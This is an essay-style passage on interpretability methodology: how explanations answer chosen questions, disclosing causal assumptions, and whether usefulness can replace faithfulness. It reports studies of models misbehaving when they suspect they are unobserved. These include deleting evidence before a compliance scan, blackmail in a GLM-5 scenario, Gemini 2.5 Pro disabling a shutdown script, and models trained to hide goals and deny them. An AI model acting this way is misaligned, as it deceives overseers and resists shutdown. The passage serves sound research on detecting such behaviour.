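The idea that explanations answer chosen questions is much older than this research. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, argues that philosophers went wrong by treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, so it also depends on the context in which somebody asks. The context supplies three things:

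- the topic, which is the fact to be explained
- the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind
- the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason that would count as an answer

For example, if we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer could be that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing it, we probably want his motives. Likewise, asking why GPT-2 Small wrote "Mary" rather than "John" is different from asking why it wrote "Mary" rather than "the".

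According to van Fraassen, an all-knowing being would have all the information it needed to answer any why-question, but that information would not be an explanation until the being took an interest in something in particular. Researchers who have a network's weights are in a similar position, although they can't work out the answers as easily.

Context still doesn't determine whether an explanation is true. In van Fraassen's theory, someone who answers "Why this rather than that?" claims that this happened, that the alternatives didn't, and that the reason they give is true. We judge the answer by how probable the reason is, how strongly it favours what happened over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men and rejects Janet. "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain the rejection. But each department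 admits men and women at about the same rate, and women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. "Janet applied to the history department" is a better answer, and once we know it, her sex no longer helps explain the rejection.

Van Fraassen also separates reasons for using a theory from reasons for believing it. He writes that caring more about one sort of question doesn't make a theory that answers more of those questions any more likely to be true. His account therefore supports declaring which questions an explanation is meant to answer, but counts against the idea that a practical use could make the explanation accurate.

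The relevance relation is the most disputed part. Normally, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But in a story by van Fraassen, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at every sunset, so the shadow he wanted explains the height. Whether this answers the question of why the tower is that high depends on whether the questioner is interested in people's desires or only in the geometry.

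Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If anything can count as relevant, anything can explain anything. If there are limits, then being explanatory is an objective merit of a theory, beyond fitting what we observe, and van Fraassen denies that there is any such merit. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen, replying that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context in his theory.

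The objection matters for anyone who lets people declare their own questions. Suppose a bank's model ignores the colour of the application form, but the branch that uses blue forms has poorer customers. A rejected applicant asks why, and the bank answers, "Because your form was blue." Her form was blue, and blue forms are rejected more often. Her income would make the colour irrelevant, just as Janet's department made her sex irrelevant. But van Fraassen says that one fact can displace another in this way only if it is the kind of answer the question asks for. If the bank declares that only facts about the form are relevant, her income doesn't count and the bad answer is still accepted. In ordinary conversation, the context would probably prevent this because the applicant would never agree to that restriction, but a bank that writes its own declaration doesn't need her agreement.

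Researchers who study networks can easily rule out the colour of the form as a reason by changing it, leaving everything else alone, and seeing that the decision stays the same. A reason then counts only if the model's output depends on it. Van Fraassen wanted to keep claims about what would have happened out of the meaning of "because", so he might not welcome this test. But researchers can test such claims by running the model again with a different form, so they have little reason to share his reluctance.

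### Choosing a flattering task

Someone who likes explanation C could declare a task that covers only positive inputs, and C would get a perfect score. The paper that gives the formal definition acknowledges that the definition can't prevent this, and recommends that people report the task they chose so that readers can see what the score leaves out.

They also point out that removing questions from a task can only add to the explanations that answer all the remaining questions perfectly. This is a safeguard, because C gets its perfect score on positive inputs only by tying with A and B, so its supporter can't say that the test singled it out. Hu and colleagues describe the reverse case, a mouse experiment in which adding a test counts against one explanation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, both halves of its brain hold a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When researchers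 briefly silenced one half, its pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the waiting period ended. The first result alone could mean that each half restores its own pattern. The second makes this unlikely and suggests that the intact half had restored the other.

However, as the researchers state, the safeguard applies only when some admissible explanation is perfect, and readable explanations of large networks seldom are. Suppose we admit only A and C, and give equal weight to ordinary behaviour on all inputs and to the sign reversal. A and C then tie at 0.25. If we drop the sign reversal, A scores 0 and wins. Removing a question has produced a single winner, and leaving out rival explanations can do the same. If nobody considers A or B, C wins every task, although its score may still show that it is a poor explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI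 Interpretability* recommends that readers treat a short list of candidates as an assumption, not a finding.

These declarations should also be made before the explanation is tested. Otherwise, a researcher could try ten tasks, find one on which a favourite explanation does well, and report only that task in full. Psychologists faced a similar problem when many of their published results failed to replicate, and one remedy was to register an analysis before running it. Interpretability researchers could register their questions, candidates and tolerance in the same way.

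The researchers exempt exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of what people understand from an explanation from this requirement. They don't expect every paper to write out the formula, only that its authors could name the three parts if asked.

### Stating the assumptions

Even when a task is well chosen, people can draw a conclusion that the result doesn't support. For example, a probe may accurately read sentiment from a network, but that doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

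Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, a successful swap shows that a network uses a certain direction only if the swap didn't activate a dormant pathway.

Economists already work this way. Someone who estimates the effect of a training course on wages might assume that people who took the course are otherwise like people who didn't, once we account for their age and education. Readers may well doubt this, but they know what to doubt. Lin and Liu propose five rules for interpretability papers:

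1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

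None of these rules asks what anyone will use the explanation for.

Lin and Liu apply their rules to Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name. Wang and colleagues' paper would have to assume that the circuit includes every route by which the model picks the name, that swapping activations doesn't create new routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. The list is useful, but Lin and Liu are a little unfair to complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways, which Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. Wang and colleagues had also tested whether their circuit was complete, and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

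Lin and Liu checked whether ten well-known papers stated such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score, such as faithfulness or alignment, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more partly did so. The other two were about the failures of such tests. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people again found no section on assumptions. Both judged that a score had replaced the assumptions in 19 papers, and at least one of them judged so in 26.

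The finding of none out of 30 is much weaker than it sounds. The two people saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed, scoring 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether a score had replaced them, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The smaller audit is better evidence because it covered the main texts, but only one person coded the papers, and they weren't a random sample. Lin and Liu accept that neither audit shows how common the problem is.

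People who explain a model through a sparse autoencoder often assume that the autoencoder finds the features the model uses. Leask and others (2025) tested this by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. If earlier papers had stated this assumption, readers would have known that the finding put those papers' conclusions in doubt.

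Lin and Liu recognise that a section on assumptions could become a formality. A researcher could write "we assume that the circuit is complete" in every paper without thinking about it. The fourth rule is the best protection against this. Under it, a researcher who assumes that a circuit is complete would have to test the assumption, as Wang and colleagues did, or at least say what result would show that it is false, which is much harder to copy from one paper to the next.

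## Can usefulness replace faithfulness?

Many people who study networks care less about whether a description of a mechanism is correct than about what they can do with it. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now judge their work by whether it helps solve a particular problem, an approach known as pragmatic interpretability.

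Researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness start with a real goal, such as finding out whether a future model is plotting against its developers. They can rarely study it directly, so they pick a proxy task, a smaller task on today's models with an objective measure of success. A proxy is good if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the real goal. They also try the simplest methods first, even if those don't look inside the network.

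### Lessons from sparse autoencoders

Their reasons come partly from their own work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would be ideal but is unrealistic, and it isn't clear how much error is acceptable or what people could do with a slightly lower error.

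Researchers learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget something using autoencoders had similarly poor results. Autoencoders did seem to help with detecting personal information, though not on English text alone.

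Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody was looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The DeepMind team concluded that autoencoders are useful for exploration, but that someone who already knows what to look for should build a dataset of examples instead. Low reconstruction error would not have led them to this judgement about usefulness.

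### Steering a model that suspects a test

Their main example of a success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly on several safety tests but often wrote that somebody seemed to be testing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one, the model is given information that a compliance scan will expose its misconduct, and it can delete the evidence without leaving a record.

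Researchers wanted to know whether the model would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test. They wrote pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other describing ordinary use, and calculated:

steering vector = activation on the test prompt − activation on the ordinary prompt

new activation = old activation − strength × steering vector

They also subtracted the directions of some autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The last column below shows the largest effects they found.

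| Test | Model said it suspected a test | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most vectors had a smaller effect on the honeypots, between 1% and 5%, or none. When the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features as a control, the model took no harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took harmful actions on about 11% of the honeypots without any steering, so Sonnet 4.5 still did slightly better.

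A safety test had stopped working, and people who knew how to change a model's activations partly repaired it. The DeepMind team sees this as interpretability at its most useful. Autoencoder features worked no better than the simple vectors, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions.

### What did the vector change?

The experiment shows that subtracting certain vectors makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often on some tests, but not that those vectors represent suspicion of a test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for steering in general. If adding a vector reliably changes behaviour, researchers have found a way to control the model. They still don't know whether the model itself uses that direction to represent a concept, because the vector could mix several concepts or act through a mechanism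 that the model doesn't normally use.

At least three descriptions fit the honeypot result:

- The vector represents suspicion of a test, and the model behaves worse when it feels unobserved.
- The vector mixes suspicion with a sense of right and wrong, and removing the second causes the harm.
- Subtracting the vector impairs the model's reasoning, so it takes whatever actions are available without thinking about them.

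Anthropic raises all three possibilities. It can't rule out the second, but considers it less likely because the prompts used to create the vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour. The third is also hard to dismiss, since the researchers chose the steering strength partly to maximise the visible effect without garbling the output. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares many steering methods and finds that side effects generally grow with the intended effect.

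These descriptions lead to different predictions about a model that already believes it is dealing with real users. Subtracting the vector should change very little if it represents only suspicion, but the model should still behave worse if the vector also represents a sense of right and wrong. The financial crimes test is a little like this case, because the model rarely mentioned a test. Steering caused no harmful actions there, which fits the suspicion-only description, but the model may have had suspicions it didn't mention, or the scenarios may not have been tempting enough.

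### Better controls

The ten random features make it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. But random directions may be too weak a baseline, as random neurons were in Yavuz's work on capital cities. The UK's AI Security Institute tried similar steering on an open model, GLM-5, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, a vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" made the model say it was in a test and behave well. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected a real effect of suspecting a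 test.

A stricter control would have the same origin as the real vector but none of its meaning, which is hard to arrange. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector intended to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It compared this vector with several kinds of control, with strengths adjusted so that every vector disturbed unrelated text equally.

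None of 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the real vector. Another 320 controls were made from the same pairs of examples, but with a random selection of the pairs reversed, so that "sycophantic minus honest" became "honest minus sycophantic". Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector narrowly failed the test set in advance.

But the reversed pairs don't always cancel out. About a quarter of these controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8. These controls were partly copies of the vector they were supposed to test. The random directions were almost perpendicular to it, so they were easy to beat. Neither comparison shows that the vector's effect comes specifically from sycophancy.

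Even vectors with relevant labels can be hard to tell apart by their effects. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features related to sycophancy increased its awareness of evaluation about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Someone who tried only the scheming features could have given a convincing explanation based on scheming.

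### Pushing a direction and reading it

Steering a model along a direction can also change its behaviour even if the direction doesn't explain much of what the model does on its own. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made a direction for evaluation awareness in each of six open models. At the best layer, the direction separated test prompts from real users' prompts fairly well, but it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to say it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions.

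Yet when they steered four of the models along these directions, the models talked more about being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 at the most effective settings. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least 93.9% of each model's normal answers scored 0, leaving very little variation to predict. Anthropic found a similar pattern in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. When that version didn't mention a test, the relevant features predicted misbehavior better than chance, but only weakly.

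Researchers can check a steering vector more directly if they already know how the model behaves outside tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) more often when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering against evaluation awareness made it write code during a test as it would in ordinary use. They had calculated the vector from the model before this training, so the vector couldn't have been a disguised instruction about type hints.

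This is good evidence that such steering can predict behaviour outside the test, which is what an evaluator wants from it. It also gives some support to the description. But nobody has an independent record of what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it believed the honeypots were real, so 8% could be too high or too low.

If usefulness is the only standard, a vector also has to compete with methods that involve no description of the network. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to produce a marker when it detected an evaluation. Adding a line to its instructions saying, in effect, that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, and prompts worked better than steering vectors overall. Telling the model that it was deployed was much less effective, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

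### Looking for hidden behaviour

Proxy tasks can also test understanding, and the DeepMind team encourages using them this way. Researchers can use an explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then check the prediction. For example, the team studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, a clearer instruction should fix the problem. When the team told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This test could have shown that the explanation was wrong, and it didn't require examining the model's activations.

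An auditing game is a more demanding test of usefulness. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Autoencoders helped them find it. Nanda and colleagues admire this work but point out that a small fraction of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious, so a good search tool could help a lot. They add that a real hidden goal might leave no such evidence.

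Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained further not to confess it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acts as the investigator and can chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour.

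| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model writes many prompts that make the target produce the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings that the target must use to begin its answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model, and steering towards honesty made the investigator worse. Tools that use activations did raise the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. These tools made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations.

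These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A human expert might do better with the same autoencoder.

An auditing game penalises false guesses in a way that steering doesn't. Someone who reports "secret loyalty" when the behaviour is flattery gets no credit, however useful the report looks. But investigators can name the behaviour without knowing how the network produces it. An autoencoder label could also lead them to the right guess while misdescribing what its feature does inside the model. The game therefore tests whether a method leads people to true conclusions about behaviour, which is closer to behavioural faithfulness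 than to mechanistic faithfulness.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

People who work towards a proxy can improve the score without getting closer to the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could stop tracking the goal, and to replace the proxy when this happens.

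A steering vector can be useful on one task but not on another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests published steering vectors on multiple-choice questions and on open-ended answers. The vector for refusing requests had a large effect when the model chose between A and B but no detectable effect when it wrote freely. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in free writing. A researcher who used the multiple-choice test as a proxy for open-ended answers would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector.

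A deeper objection, from Joshi and colleagues, is that success on a proxy is informative only if it has identified something that also matters outside the proxy. Suppose two explanations of a network both predict success on the proxy, but only one predicts success on the real goal. Success on the proxy then gives no reason to prefer either. In their view, anyone who judges explanations by a proxy and applies the result elsewhere still assumes an answer to which explanation is right.

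*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A model translates sentences into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has masculine and feminine forms. In its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or it might detect men, which would be correct. Either way, it would be active on the same training sentences, so a proxy built from similar sentences couldn't distinguish the two descriptions. An auditor can find out whether the model is biased only by testing it on new sentences, about female doctors or male nurses.

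Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted data but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Joshi and colleagues see the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data as a case of the same problem. Because the training data didn't determine which features should keep working, they don't consider the failure a reason to give up on autoencoders.

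The DeepMind team can reasonably reply that it discovered the failure by testing on unfamiliar data. A proxy can include new kinds of input, and researchers can add more as they think of them. Joshi and colleagues prefer to prove in advance which features the data can identify, which relies on assumptions that may not hold once people use the model. But the objection is still partly right, because a researcher who adds male nurses to the test is checking which description of the neuron is true.

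How much of an explanation has to be true depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can work even if its features mix several concepts, as long as a straight boundary still separates the two answers. Steering a model may need only the group of directions that belong to a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual features.

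### Uses that nobody can specify yet

Nanda and colleagues accept that proxy tasks are hardest to choose for the models that worry people most. They think it is extremely important to detect deception in future models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but they know too little about what those models will look like to study the problem productively. A proxy task built for such models today might test for the wrong thing.

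Some researchers conclude that curiosity is a better guide than usefulness. David Bau argues that nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement asked readers to imagine Darwin planning the practical benefits of evolution before working out the theory. Leo Gao similarly argues for full understanding because it would produce knowledge more likely to apply to future models.

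The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do such work, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, then looking for a task on which the new idea makes a difference. Two weeks is a short time to test an idea that might matter in ten years, although the team allows extensions and longer periods for slow experiments.

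A useful method may stop working on future models, and a correct explanation may stop applying, because a true account of GPT-2 Small could describe quirks that later models don't share. A faithful explanation still has an advantage over a record of past successes, because researchers who know why a method works have some idea of which changes would make it fail.

### Usefulness as one standard among several

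Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a less drastic change. They call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. Research is more actionable when it includes a precise account of what to do and evidence that doing it helps. The field often lacks both. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable.

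They want actionability to be a core standard, but they don't require every project to meet it immediately, and they don't use it to replace faithfulness. For work that changes a model's output, they list four things to check:

- The method should be compared with ordinary ones, such as prompting and further training.
- Changing the components named in the explanation should produce the predicted effect.
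- The finding should hold for other inputs, models and training runs.
- The intervention should leave unrelated behaviour alone.

The second is mechanistic faithfulness, and the last two would help catch a vector with the wrong label. Explanations for users have further requirements. A doctor, for example, has to understand an explanation and make better decisions with it. Orgad and colleagues note that an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be unusable.

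They also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model really behaves. This is true only if the application would have failed if the finding were false. The Gemini experiment meets this condition fairly well, since a model determined to avoid shutdown might have ignored the clearer instruction. The honeypot experiment meets it less well, because subtracting a vector that weakened the model's ethics could have produced the same 8%.
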